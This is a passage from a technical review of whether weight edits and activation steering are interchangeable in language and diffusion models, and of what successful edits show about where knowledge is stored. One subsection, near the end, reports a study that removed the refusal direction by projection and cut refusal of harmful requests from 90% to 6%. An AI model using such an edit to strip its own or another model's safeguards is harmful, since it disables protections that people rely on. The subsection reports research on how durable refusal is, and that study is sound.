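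These vectors worked mainly through attention from the image to the prompt. When the image tokens attended to the prompt representations from the unsteered model instead, only 20.5% of the improvement in spelling remained. The same replacement in the tuned model left 26.4%, so steering and tuning seem to improve spelling by much the same mechanism.

Fitted constant vectors reproduced the score better than the average shift in activations did, recovering 94.4% of the improvement for spelling compared with 21.5%. The part of the fitted vectors perpendicular to the average shift kept nearly all of their effect. The constant $\Delta W\mu$ gives the closest match to one layer's output, but later layers may respond much more strongly to some small differences than to others.

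Constant vectors did less well when fine-tuning had taught the model something new. For LoRAs trained to draw one of six fictional people, the vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness, and a LoRA with the same parameter count recovered more. After reinforcement learning, a LoRA of that size had no detectable advantage over the vectors. This fits the authors' hypothesis that reinforcement learning mainly steers these models towards things they can already compute.

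### Training only the biases for mathematics

*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar hypothesis in language models. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a steering vector at the end of each layer and left the original weights unchanged. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

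| What training could change | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.63% | 29.26% | 1.08% | 66.03% |
| One vector per layer | 73.84% | 79.89% | 70.36% | 87.22% |
| LoRA of rank 4 | 76.49% | 85.41% | 74.24% | 85.41% |
| All weights | 78.91% | 86.49% | 76.49% | 87.22% |

The vectors came within seven points of full training in every model and matched it in one. On MATH, a harder set of problems, they scored higher than full training in Qwen2.5-1.5B (51.39% against 44.48%) but fell about five points short in two other models. LoRA usually narrowed the gap, which suggests that input-dependent changes help somewhat.

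Sinii and colleagues conclude that the original models could already reason and that training amplified this ability. The improvement may be smaller than it looks because the starting scores were very low. Training rewarded an answer only if it was correct and in a required format, so a model that solved the problem but ignored the format would have scored zero. Learning the format could account for part of the gain.

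### Control and coherence

Xu and colleagues compared direct weight changes, LoRA and steering vectors over a range of strengths. For each question $q$, they prepared one answer $A_+$ that showed a concept and another, $A_-$, that showed its opposite. With $P_+$ and $P_-$ as the probabilities the model gives to these answers, they measured

$$\text{preference} = \log\frac{P_+}{P_-}, \qquad \text{utility} = \log\frac{P_+ + P_-}{1 - P_+ - P_-}.$$

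If the two answers have probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01, preference is 1.10 and utility is −3.18. If an intervention changes the probabilities to 0.008 and 0.0001, preference rises to 4.38 but utility falls to −4.81, because the model is now less likely to give either answer.

In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, all three kinds of intervention produced similar curves. Preference changed almost in proportion to strength at first and then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and declined in both directions. Xu and colleagues suggest that strong interventions of any kind push activations out of the region where the later layers work well.

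This explanation is plausible, but the curves are only modest evidence for it. The formula that Xu and colleagues fitted to preference has nine adjustable constants, so a good fit is not surprising. Their utility measure also counts only the two prepared answers, so a model that switched to an equally good third answer would score lower on it.

The method used to find each steering vector had a large effect. On a test of psychopathic tendencies where the two original models scored 50%, vectors computed from mean differences scored 53% and 55%, while vectors trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning scored 97% on both models. Direct weight changes and LoRA scored 97% to 100% with the same training. Comparing a trained LoRA with an untrained steering vector can therefore greatly exaggerate the advantage of changing weights.

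### What steering before the MLP leaves out

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, set out the conditions under which steering can replace fine-tuning. They consider a common kind of MLP with three matrices, which returns

$$W_d\,m, \qquad m = \phi(W_g h)\odot(W_u h),$$

where $\phi$ is a nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A small shift to $h$ before the MLP changes $m$, and the old matrix $W_d$ then acts on the result. Fine-tuning can change $m$ through $W_g$ and $W_u$ in much the same way, but it also changes $W_d$ itself. To first order, this adds

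$$(\Delta W_d)\,m,$$

a term that steering before the MLP does not have. Steering after the MLP can supply it, but the shift has to vary with the input, because $m$ does.

Adila and colleagues therefore use small trained networks, or adapters, that compute the shift from the current activation:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + W_2\,\phi(W_1h).$$

In the linear version, which leaves out $\phi$, the shift is $W_2W_1h$. This has the same form as LoRA but acts on the residual stream instead of a weight matrix. The adapters steer activations, but they are not steering vectors because the shift depends on $h$.

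These adapters sit after each block, where a shift can also make up for changes in attention. Averaged over six benchmarks, they scored within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning in four language models, while fixed vectors in the same places scored 1.7 to 4.7 points below it. A rank-one adapter, whose shift has a fixed direction but a varying size, did better than the fixed vector in three of the four models. The adapters had more parameters than the vectors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of making the shift depend on the input.

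Zhu and Khalili tested that benefit more directly. They fitted a quadratic function to classify activations and steered along its gradient, which varies with the activation but can still be built into a layer's weights. When they replaced this varying shift with its average, Llama-2-7B's combined score for truthful and informative answers fell from 20.4% to 13.5%. But an ordinary mean-difference vector scored 18.8%, so the varying shift was only slightly better than the best constant they tried.

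### Separating the skip connection from the MLP

Adila and colleagues also found functions that neither their steering nor a weight change can produce alone. A simplified block adds the MLP's output to the block's input, giving $x + W_2F(x)$, where $W_2$ is now the MLP's last matrix and $F(x)$ is the input to that matrix. Changing only $W_2$ leaves the first term, $x$, unchanged. Steering after the block acts on the sum, so it must change both terms together.

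Suppose $x$ is a single number, $W_2$ is 1, and $F$ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. We want the block to return 5 when $x = 1$ and −3 when $x = -1$.

| What can change | Block's output | At $x = 1$ | At $x = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ | 2 | −1 |
| A fixed vector after the block | $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + c$ | $2 + c$ | $-1 + c$ |
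| The MLP's last weight | $x + a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ | $1 + a$ | −1 |
| A linear adapter after the block | $\beta\,(x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x))$ | $2\beta$ | $-\beta$ |
| The last weight and the adapter | $\beta\,(x + a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x))$ | $\beta(1+a)$ | $-\beta$ |

Only the last option can reach both targets, with $\beta = 3$ and $a = \tfrac23$. The proposition applies to a single block with $F$ fixed. Fine-tuning a whole model can also change $F$ and the input $x$ from earlier layers, so the same limit may not apply.

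Adila and colleagues found that training a LoRA and an adapter together did not help much at first, because both learned nearly the same directions. They then forced the two outputs to be perpendicular, and report that joint training outperforms either method alone by up to 3.8%. That figure matches the gain over a rank-8 LoRA on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 88.5% with joint training and 84.7% with the LoRA. But the adapter alone scored 86.2%, and a rank-16 LoRA of similar total size scored 88.4%.

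Joint training beat every alternative in only three of nine combinations of model and task. The proposition shows that the two kinds of change differ, but the experiments give little reason to expect large gains from combining them.

### First-order steering

In October 2026, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, proposed a way to convert a trained weight change into a steering vector. They multiply the change by a strength $s$, giving weights $W + s\Delta W$, and treat a layer's activation as a function $h(x,s)$ of its input and the strength. A Taylor expansion around $s = 0$ gives

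$$h(x,s) = h(x,0) + s\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial s}(x,0) + r(s).$$

The middle term is an activation shift, but it still depends on $x$. Averaging the derivative over $M$ sample inputs gives a fixed vector:

$$v = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\partial h}{\partial s}(x_m,0).$$

First-order steering adds $sv$ to the activation. Dropping the remainder $r(s)$ causes an error that grows with the square of the strength:

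$$\lVert r(s)\rVert \le \tfrac12 s^2\sum_i \max\left|\frac{\partial^2 h_i}{\partial s^2}\right|,$$

where the maximum is over strengths from 0 to $s$. Averaging causes a separate error. If no two sample inputs are further apart than $L$, and $Q$ is the fastest rate at which the derivative changes with the input, the mean squared distance between the individual derivatives and $v$ is at most $L^2Q^2/2$.

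A small example shows why both errors matter. Suppose two successive layers each multiply a number by 1, and the edit raises each multiplier to $1+s$. An input $x$ then comes out as

$$(1+s)^2x = x + 2sx + s^2x.$$

The derivative at $s=0$ is $2x$. For inputs of 1 and 3, it is 2 and 6, so $v = 4$.

| Strength | Input | True change | Using that input's derivative | Using the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
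| 0.1 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.63 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 4 |

Making the edit weaker nearly removes the error from the remainder, but not the relative error from averaging. At a strength of 0.1, the fixed vector still changes the input of 1 by almost twice as much as it should. A small weight change is therefore close to an activation shift that depends on the input, but not necessarily to a fixed steering vector.

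Exact bounds take a lot of computation in a transformer. Kunda and colleagues instead developed HeRD-Merging. This method combines several trained weight changes, adds small corrections for their interactions, and penalises approximate measures of both errors.

They trained three language models to use elaborate analogies, bullet points or archaic language. A classifier counted how often a requested style appeared, alone or together with others. These are averages over the three models.

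| Method | Analogies | Bullet points | Archaic language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vectors | 2.1% | 42.9% | 37.3% | 27.4% |
| First-order vectors | 20.2% | 63.5% | 44.2% | 42.6% |
| First-order vectors with HeRD-Merging | 19.8% | 65.9% | 53.6% | 46.4% |
| The added weight changes | 74.2% | 94.3% | 66.1% | 78.2% |
| Weight changes with HeRD-Merging | 74.8% | 94.4% | 70.6% | 79.9% |

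First-order steering did better than the five other steering methods tested, the best of which averaged 30.3%. But nearly all of this advantage came from two models. In Gemma-4-E2B, first-order steering scored 32.0%, compared with 31.3% for the best alternative. The weight changes did much better still, partly because they acted on every layer while the steering vectors acted on only one, so the table doesn't show how much the conversion itself loses. The scores also don't show whether the text remained coherent.

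### Choosing between them in practice

A weight change and an activation shift that are mathematically identical can still differ in how much computation they take and how convenient they are, because an operator can either apply the change during each run or save it in the model.

| Form of the change | Extra work per token | How to undo it | How to change its strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector added during the run | one vector addition per layer | stop adding it | change the multiplier for any request |
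| Steering vector saved as a bias | none if the layer already has a bias | subtract it | save new weights |
| Projection built into the weights | none | add back the removed part | save new weights |
| Separate LoRA | two thin matrix multiplications per edited matrix | stop applying it | change the multiplier for any request |
| LoRA or other change added to the weights | none | subtract it | save new weights |

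For simple methods, computing time rarely decides the choice between editing weights and steering activations. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) reports that fixed vectors added negligible time in two Gemma-2 models. A method that uses another network to compute the vector took more than three times as long to process the prompt but added no time per generated token. Applying a full matrix to a residual stream of width 4,096 takes about 17 million multiplications per token at each place it is applied, and a low-rank matrix needs far fewer.

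A steering vector saved into the bias can be removed by subtracting it. Undoing a saved projection requires both the direction $n$ and the row $n^\top W$, which the projection removes from the original matrix $W$. If that row was stored separately, adding $n(n^\top W)$ to the new matrix restores $W$. A reflection removes no information, and applying it again restores $W$.

The multiplier also means something different in each method. Doubling a steering vector doubles the shift at the layer where it is added, but doubling a weight change that spans several layers can more than double its effect on the final activations, as in the example with two multipliers. For a projection, the natural setting is 1, which removes the component; anything higher starts to reverse it.

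Steering vectors applied at the same layer add up, and so do changes to the same matrix. Projections don't combine this way, because removing one direction can put back part of another unless the two are perpendicular. Ostermann and colleagues rate LoRA as commonly composable and the evidence for steering as mixed, although they note that combining LoRAs cleanly remains difficult. Edits that add exactly at one layer can still interfere in later layers.

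Finding the change may require more access than applying it. Computing a mean-difference vector requires only running the model and recording its activations. Training a vector or a LoRA also requires gradients, and first-order steering starts from a fine-tuned weight change. Applying a vector during a run requires control of the code that runs the model, while saving an edit requires permission to change the model file. Someone who can only send prompts to a company's model can do neither unless the company provides a way.

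Zhu and Khalili point out that a model with the steering built into its weights runs on existing software without special code. This suits a company that releases one edited model for others to download. A company that serves many customers from the same model has more reason to keep the vectors or LoRAs separate, so that each request can use a different one.

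## What a successful weight edit shows about where a concept is stored

Meng and colleagues moved the Space Needle to Paris by changing one matrix in one layer of a language model, and most facts about similar subjects stayed as they were. It is natural to conclude that this layer had stored the Space Needle's location. That argument has four premises:

1. The edit changed only layer L.
2. Afterwards, the model's output about the concept changed as intended.
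3. Little else in the output changed.
4. An edit with these effects can succeed only in the layer that stores the concept.

If all four are true, L stores the concept. Experiments can establish the first three, but the fourth is an assumption that can be false even in a network with two weights.

### Two weights, two successful edits

A network that computes $y = w_2w_1x$, with $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 3$, returns $6x$. To make it return $9x$, an editor can set $w_1$ to 3 or $w_2$ to 4.5. Both edits work for every input, so their success can't show which weight stored the factor of 6, which is the product of the two weights.

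An edit can succeed in a place that previously contributed nothing. Suppose a network computes $y = ax + bx$, with $a = 6$ and $b = 0$. Raising $b$ to 3 changes the output from $6x$ to $9x$, although $b$ had no part in producing $6x$. Transformers resemble this network because every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so one layer can correct another's output.

Saying that a layer stores a concept can mean any of three things: that some change to the layer alone produces the desired result, that the model can't produce the concept without the layer, or that the layer is the only place with that role. A successful edit establishes only the first, that the layer is sufficient for control. Testing whether it is necessary requires removing its contribution.

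| Weight | Can changing it alone give $9x$? | Does setting it to zero change the original output? |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ in $w_2w_1x$ | yes | yes |
| $w_2$ in $w_2w_1x$ | yes | yes |
| $a$ in $ax+bx$ | yes | yes |
| $b$ in $ax+bx$ | yes | no |

Removal correctly picks out $a$ in the sum, but in the product it shows only that both weights are necessary.

High specificity also doesn't show that the edited layer stored the fact. The rank-one formula can keep side effects small in any layer where the Space Needle's key differs enough from other keys, whether or not that layer originally supplied the city.

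### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues did not rely on the edit alone. They chose the layer with causal tracing, a method that estimates which activations carry a fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with a prompt that asks for the Space Needle's city. The method runs the model three times:

1. In a normal run, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researcher saves all the activations.
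2. In a second run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, and the probability falls to 0.001.
3. The third run repeats the noisy one but overwrites the activations at one token and one layer with the saved ones.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{normal}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

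If restoring some activations raised the probability to 0.462, the effect would be 0.5. In practice, researchers restore several neighbouring layers at once. Hase and colleagues usually restored the MLP outputs of five layers.

The causal tracing effect, averaged over many facts, was largest in early MLP layers, and Meng and colleagues edited those layers. But causal tracing doesn't change the weights. It shows where activations carry enough information to recover the answer, which may not be where editing the weights works best.

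### Tracing and edit success in GPT-J

Hase and colleagues compared the two, one fact at a time. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly and used ROME to replace each one with a false answer, repeating the edit at nine layers. They scored each edit by the rise in the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. An edit that raised it from 0.10 to 0.91 would score 0.9.

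If edits work best where the model stores a fact, facts with a large tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to edit at layer 6. Hase and colleagues found a weak negative correlation (−0.13) between tracing effect and edit success at that layer, and correlations close to zero at most others.

| Information used to predict edit success | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Edited layer | 94.7% |
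| Edited layer and tracing effect | 94.8% |

So once the layer was known, tracing added 0.1 percentage points.

These figures need careful interpretation because nearly all the edits worked. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last. Most of the 94.7% therefore probably reflects the failure of edits at the last layer, and scores elsewhere varied too little for tracing to predict much. Hase and colleagues also repeated the analysis with MEMIT, two kinds of fine-tuning and several other editing tasks. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variance. This left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. They found the same lack of a relationship between localization and edit success with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and with a localization method that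 sets activations to zero.

The high success rate of the edits is evidence against the assumption that an edit works only where the model stores the fact. Edits between layers 4 and 9 could change many facts for which tracing pointed to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

Hase and colleagues then looked for an editing task that tracing would predict better. Besides inserting a false answer, they tried four others:

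- Tracing reversal made the model give the answer it had produced for the noisy prompt.
- Fact erasure lowered the probability of the true answer.
- Fact amplification raised the probability of the true answer.
- Fact forcing made the model give the true answer when the subject was noisy.

Only fact forcing showed a clear relationship. With fine-tuning as the editing method, tracing explained about an additional 3% of the variance, compared with at most 1.5% in the other tasks. This makes sense because fact forcing and tracing both involve recovering the right answer from the same damaged input. Even for fact forcing, always editing an early or middle layer would have worked better than using the tracing results to choose one. The result for fact erasure matters more in practice, because someone removing a fact might expect to benefit most from knowing where it is.

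Hase and colleagues suggest that edits succeed elsewhere because one layer can override information that others have accumulated, as $b$ does in the sum. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They did not test this explanation directly.

Tracing can also point to different layers for the same fact, depending on the wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), the tracing effect for the Eiffel Tower's city peaked at layers 16, 12 and 20 for three different wordings. For the Space Needle, it peaked at layers 18 and 14 for two wordings. These are only a few examples, but they give no consistent basis for choosing a single layer to edit.

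### Replies in defence of localization

Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing is about where a run of the model carries information, while editing is about where a change has the best effect. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong. It helped to show that the subject's last token matters for recalling a fact, and ROME works better there on average than at other tokens. If their argument is right, a poor match between tracing and editing results doesn't refute a claim based on tracing, and by the same reasoning a successful edit doesn't confirm one.

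Tracing can also match edit success much better when researchers average over facts. Park and Jo traced facts in two masked diffusion language models and tried editing each range of layers. Across layers, the correlation between the average tracing effect and average edit success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits in Dream kept working in later layers where the tracing effect had faded. Two other localization methods agreed closely with tracing in both models, so the weak match in Dream was not specific to tracing.

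These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues. Some layers may be good places to edit facts in general, even though differences between individual facts don't help to choose which layer to edit. Averages over many facts can therefore support a claim about how a model usually recalls facts, but they are poor evidence that a particular layer stores the location of the Space Needle.

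A better defence of the claim that a concept is stored at a particular location would show that edits there work and equally well-designed edits elsewhere fail. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested this for the concept of truthfulness.

### Editing random attention heads

Each attention layer in a transformer has several heads that compute attention in parallel. Wang and Veitch used Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 heads. Earlier researchers had chosen the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones and added a steering vector to each. When Wang and Veitch repeated this, steering the chosen heads worked much better than steering 16 random heads, which often had no noticeable effect. This looked like strong evidence that the chosen heads encoded truthfulness.

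However, the heads and the steering vectors came from the same activations. A head that separated true from false answers poorly would also yield a poor steering vector, even if a better one existed. Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best edit at each location. They trained a rank-one weight change on pairs of truthful and untruthful answers and allowed it to write only through the selected heads.

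The advantage of the chosen heads then disappeared. Edits to 16 random heads often worked just as well, and nearly matched training with no restriction on the heads. Wang and Veitch also edited 24 randomly chosen heads, one at a time. Five of these edits were as effective as training the whole model, though none of the five heads distinguished true answers from false ones especially well.

As Wang and Veitch describe it, the restriction limited which heads an edit could write through, but the strength of the edit could still depend on the outputs of every head in the same layer. An edit through a single random head may therefore have used the outputs of other heads to determine when it should be strong. Still, the experiment shows that a comparison with random locations can mislead if the editing method suits the proposed location better. The chosen heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice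 questions, so they may have some special role in how the model ranks fixed answers.

### Knowledge in diffusion transformer blocks

Many recent image generators are diffusion transformers, which replace the older convolutional denoising network with a stack of transformer blocks. In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025), Zarei, Basu and colleagues looked for the blocks responsible for particular subjects in three of these models: PixArt-α (28 blocks), FLUX (57) and SANA (10). The subjects included artists' styles, celebrities, copyrighted characters, landmarks, animals, and violent or sexual content.

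Their method measures how much a word adds to the picture at each block. For image location $i$ and word $j$, the contribution is

$$\Big\lVert \sum_h a^h_{ij}\,v^h_j\,W^h_O \Big\rVert,$$

where $a^h_{ij}$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from the location to the word, $v^h_j$ is the word's attention value, and $W^h_O$ is the head's output matrix. Zarei and colleagues averaged this over locations, prompts and starting noise, then ranked the blocks. To check the ranking, they sent a neutral prompt to the top blocks and the original prompt to the rest. With "the Batman walking through a desert", for example, the top blocks received "a character walking through a desert".

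The number of blocks from which a name had to be withheld depended on the subject and the model. In PixArt-α, withholding the artist's name from four blocks was enough to remove the style for about 80% of artists. Picasso's style took six to eight blocks and Van Gogh's about twelve. In FLUX, withholding the name from the top blocks removed characters, landmarks and celebrities more effectively than animals. Most subjects were concentrated in a few blocks in SANA but spread more widely in PixArt-α.

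This test removes the name from the prompt, so it can support a claim of necessity that an edit alone could not. If Batman disappears when four blocks receive "a character" instead of his name, the model needs to read his name in those blocks. His appearance could still depend on weights in other blocks that turn the signal into a cape and mask.

Zarei and colleagues then fine-tuned only the top blocks. They changed nine blocks to teach PixArt-α a new subject, such as someone's dog, from a few photographs. Compared with full fine-tuning, the model followed prompts better, its images of other dogs changed less, and its FID was better. They changed five blocks to remove the styles of 30 artists, one at a time. This removed the styles about as well as full fine-tuning and did less damage to related styles and overall quality. It was also 15% to 20% faster and used about 30% less memory.

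These gains are useful, but they were measured mainly against changing every block. Fine-tuning fewer weights often causes less damage wherever the weights are, as Bau and colleagues' GAN experiments suggested. A comparison with five or nine randomly chosen blocks would show how much the localization contributed.

### The dispute over memorized images

Some prompts make Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce a training photograph almost exactly, whatever the starting noise. A memorized image is a good test of storage because researchers know what the model has retained and can measure whether it reappears after an edit.

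In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) searched the cross-attention layers for neurons responsible for memorization, where a neuron is one output of the attention-value matrix $W_V$. They selected neurons with unusual activations on a memorized prompt, switched them off, and then discarded any that made no difference. For exact copies of training images, a median of four neurons remained. Twenty-eight images depended on a single neuron, and two neurons together accounted for 17% of the exact copies.

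Switching off the selected neurons reduced similarity to the original photograph from 0.83 to 0.09, on a scale where 1 is an exact match. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers left it at 0.80. Overall image quality hardly changed even with 750 neurons off. Hintersdorf and colleagues described the neurons as responsible for memorization, but noted that the neurons only trigger the copying, which other parts of the network carry out.

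Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located*, made a broader claim about the closely related Stable Diffusion 1.5. They scored each weight in the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, the equivalent of a language model's MLP, by multiplying the weight's size by the strength of its input:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\lVert H_j\rVert.$$

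Here $H_j$ collects the activations of input $j$ over a set of memorized prompts. Chavhan and colleagues selected weights that scored in the top 1% of their row and higher than they did for an empty prompt. Different sets of memorized prompts selected many of the same weights, so they concluded that memorized images share a small subspace. Setting the selected weights to zero stopped the model from copying memorized images. But because the comparison was with an empty prompt, some of the shared weights may respond to any detailed prompt.

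All five people who wrote *Finding NeMo* later helped to test both methods in *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026). The team applied each method to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tried to recover the images by changing the model's input. They started from the text encoder's vectors for the original prompt and adjusted them by gradient descent for 50 steps. The table shows similarity to the training image and how often at least one of ten generated pictures was a copy.

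| Model | Input | Similarity | Images reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | memorized prompt | 0.90 | 98% |
| Hintersdorf and colleagues' neurons removed | same prompt | 0.33 | 20% |
| The same | optimised vectors | 0.91 | 99% |
| Chavhan and colleagues' weights removed | same prompt | 0.20 | 0% |
| The same | optimised vectors | 0.76 | 72% |
| Original | prompt for an image that was not memorized | 0.17 | 0% |
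| The same | optimised vectors | 0.48 | 0% |

The last row matters because a long enough search can make the model draw almost any picture. Kowalczuk and colleagues needed more than 500 steps to reproduce an image the model had not memorized. Recovery within 50 steps therefore shows that the edited models still contained most of what they needed to copy the memorized images.

Kowalczuk and colleagues also looked for a consistent location for one memorized image. They optimised 100 random sets of vectors, and all 100 became inputs that reproduced the image. The inputs were further apart after optimisation than before, and their activations differed about as much as those for prompts of different memorized images. Neither of the two localization methods reliably selected the same weights across these inputs. With Chavhan and colleagues' method, the overlap between two selections (shared weights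 divided by all selected weights) was below 0.6 in most layers. The overlap appeared higher for Hintersdorf and colleagues' neurons, partly because layers with no selected neurons counted as perfect agreement.

The overlap for one image was similar to the overlap between different images. Kowalczuk and colleagues take this as evidence against localization. It is weaker evidence against a shared subspace, since different images would then be expected to use the same weights. The recovery of the images after pruning is stronger evidence. Removing 10% of the weights instead of 1% eliminated the copies but also badly damaged the model's other pictures.

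The original neurons and weights are therefore important for copying the image from the usual prompt, but the model can make the copy without them. The image might still have a compact location, such as a small set of convolution weights that neither method examined, which many inputs could reach by different routes.

Kowalczuk and colleagues had more success when they fine-tuned the whole model to draw similar but different pictures from inputs found by the same search. New searches then recovered only 2% of the images, and FID improved slightly from 14.44 to 13.61. LoRA fine-tuning did not work. They conclude that removal has to be global, which is sensible practical advice given these results. But a successful edit doesn't show that every layer it changed stored the images, or that no other layer did.

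### The best layer depends on what the model learns

Even if several locations can support an edit, they may support different kinds of edit. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained LoRAs in the early, middle or late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, or in all of them. The tasks included learning a made-up word for a familiar concept and learning a new fact. They tested whether the model learned the target, applied it in new contexts, and avoided applying it where it didn't belong.

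Training only the early layers taught the model new words almost as well as training all the layers, scoring 97.2% compared with 99.7%. It was also better at avoiding inappropriate uses of the words, at 68.0% compared with 39.7%, but 44 percentage points worse at transferring them to new contexts. For new facts, training the early layers scored only 32.4% on learning and 20.4% on transfer, compared with 52.1% and 63.1% for the late layers and 89.6% and 82.0% for all the layers.

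Late layers also transferred facts better than early ones in the four other models tested. ROME and MEMIT, by contrast, usually edit facts in early or middle layers. The comparison isn't exact, because the LoRAs taught new facts while ROME replaced known ones, and the models differed. Even so, the best place for an edit seems to depend on the method and the task, which makes it an unreliable guide to where the model already stores something.

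The experiments show that location matters, because the choice of layers affected whether the model merely learned a response or could also use it in the right situations. But Ramnauth and Scassellati explicitly reject the stronger conclusion that each kind of learning has its own isolated module. The choice of model explained more of the variation in their results than the task did (34.2% compared with 25.0%).

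### Refusal that returned while the edit stayed in place

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* reports a test of whether refusal still depends on the same direction after further training. Glass, Tucker and colleagues added a projection to five language models to remove or weaken the direction associated with refusing harmful requests. The average refusal rate fell from 90% to 6%. It rose to 61% after they fine-tuned the models on ordinary question-and-answer data in which roughly 0.1% of the examples were refusals. In one model, SOLAR-10.7B, the rate returned to its original level.

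One might expect the training to have restored the missing weights. To check, Glass and colleagues compared the fine-tuning change $U$ with the original edit $E$. The share of the edit that training reversed is

$$-\frac{\langle U, E\rangle}{\lVert E\rVert^2},$$

where $\langle U,E\rangle$ multiplies the two changes entry by entry and adds the results. Subtracting the whole edit would give 1. In every run, the share was below 0.8%, so refusal had returned with the edit almost completely intact.

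The removed weight pattern was therefore not necessary for refusing in the fine-tuned models. It may still have been necessary in the original models, because training could have built a new mechanism or strengthened one that had mattered little. Glass and colleagues did not determine which happened. They found that training changed the weights along the refusal direction 2.9 times as much as along random directions, but in a pattern nearly perpendicular to the one they had removed. The mechanism that training built or strengthened might therefore still use that direction in part.

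After reinforcement learning, which gave a weaker signal in favour of refusing, the average refusal rate was only 7%. Someone who checked only the weights would have found the edit intact in both cases and missed the difference in behaviour.

### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

All these studies look for a concept in predefined units, such as layers, heads and neurons, but a model may organise its computations differently. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposes attribution-based parameter decomposition, which treats all the weights as one long vector and tries to split it into components that correspond to the network's mechanisms. A component can include weights from several layers, so this method could represent a factor that depends on both $w_1$ and $w_2$ without assigning it to either.

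The components have to add up to the original weights, and each should be as simple as possible. The model should also need only a few of them for any one input. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a later version of the method to a complete but small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces,

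$$W \approx \sum_c u_cv_c^\top,$$

and allowed more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. Each piece has the same form as a rank-one update, with $u_c$ as its output vector.

The method decides which components an input needs by removing the others, wholly or partly, in many combinations. It also searches for the combinations that would do the most damage. This guards against a trivial solution that invents one component for every training example. Such a component could reproduce the right output for its own example when all the others were off, without showing how the model works, but leaving some of the others on would disrupt the result.

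Many of the pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues found had interpretable roles, and the pieces in attention layers typically extended across several heads. Searching for a single head that performs a task may therefore be a mistake. As a proof of concept, they also changed one piece's output vector by hand, which altered the model's predictions of emoticons as intended. Like any successful edit, this supports the claim that changing the piece is sufficient to change the behavior, but evidence that the piece is necessary has to come from the removal tests.

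Those tests were only partly successful. The KL divergence between the model's predictions and the original predictions, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination and 40.2 after 320 steps. Removing certain combinations of pieces that the method had classified as unnecessary could therefore still change the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues note that requiring complete robustness might rule out reasonable explanations, because an adversary can exploit small amounts of noise in otherwise inactive weights. They don't yet know how much robustness is enough, and they have no general measure of how simple a component is.

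### Evidence that would support a storage claim

To make a convincing claim about where a concept is stored, researchers need to specify what that location is supposed to do. If they claim only that layer 6 can control an answer, they need a successful edit and a check for side effects. Showing that the model needs layer 6 to produce the answer requires them to remove the layer's contribution and then try hard to recover the answer with reworded prompts and optimised inputs. The same search should fail for something the model never learned, as in Kowalczuk and colleagues' study.

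To show that layer 6 is the only such place, researchers would have to compare the best edit there with the best edit at other locations, including random ones, using the same number of trainable weights and the same training data for each. Wang and Veitch regard necessity or uniqueness as the strongest standard for localization. They accept that weaker definitions might be useful, but not one under which a random location does just as well.

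A claim about where an individual fact is stored should also predict how removing part of a layer affects that fact. If tracing assigns one fact to layer 6 and another to layer 18, removing a small part of layer 6 should damage the first fact more than the second, and the reverse should hold for layer 18. Results averaged over hundreds of facts can't establish whether individual facts follow this pattern.

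Researchers could also test localization methods on models where they know part of the answer. They might teach a model an invented fact while allowing only one layer to change, then ask a second team to find that layer. The LoRAs that Ramnauth and Scassellati trained in separate groups of layers could provide many such models. If tracing or parameter decomposition repeatedly found the right layers, researchers would have much more reason to trust it on facts learned in ordinary training. A miss would be harder to interpret, because the unchanged layers also help to recognise the subject and produce the answer, so the fact could depend on both old and new weights.

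## Whether an edit changes what the model knows or only what it outputs

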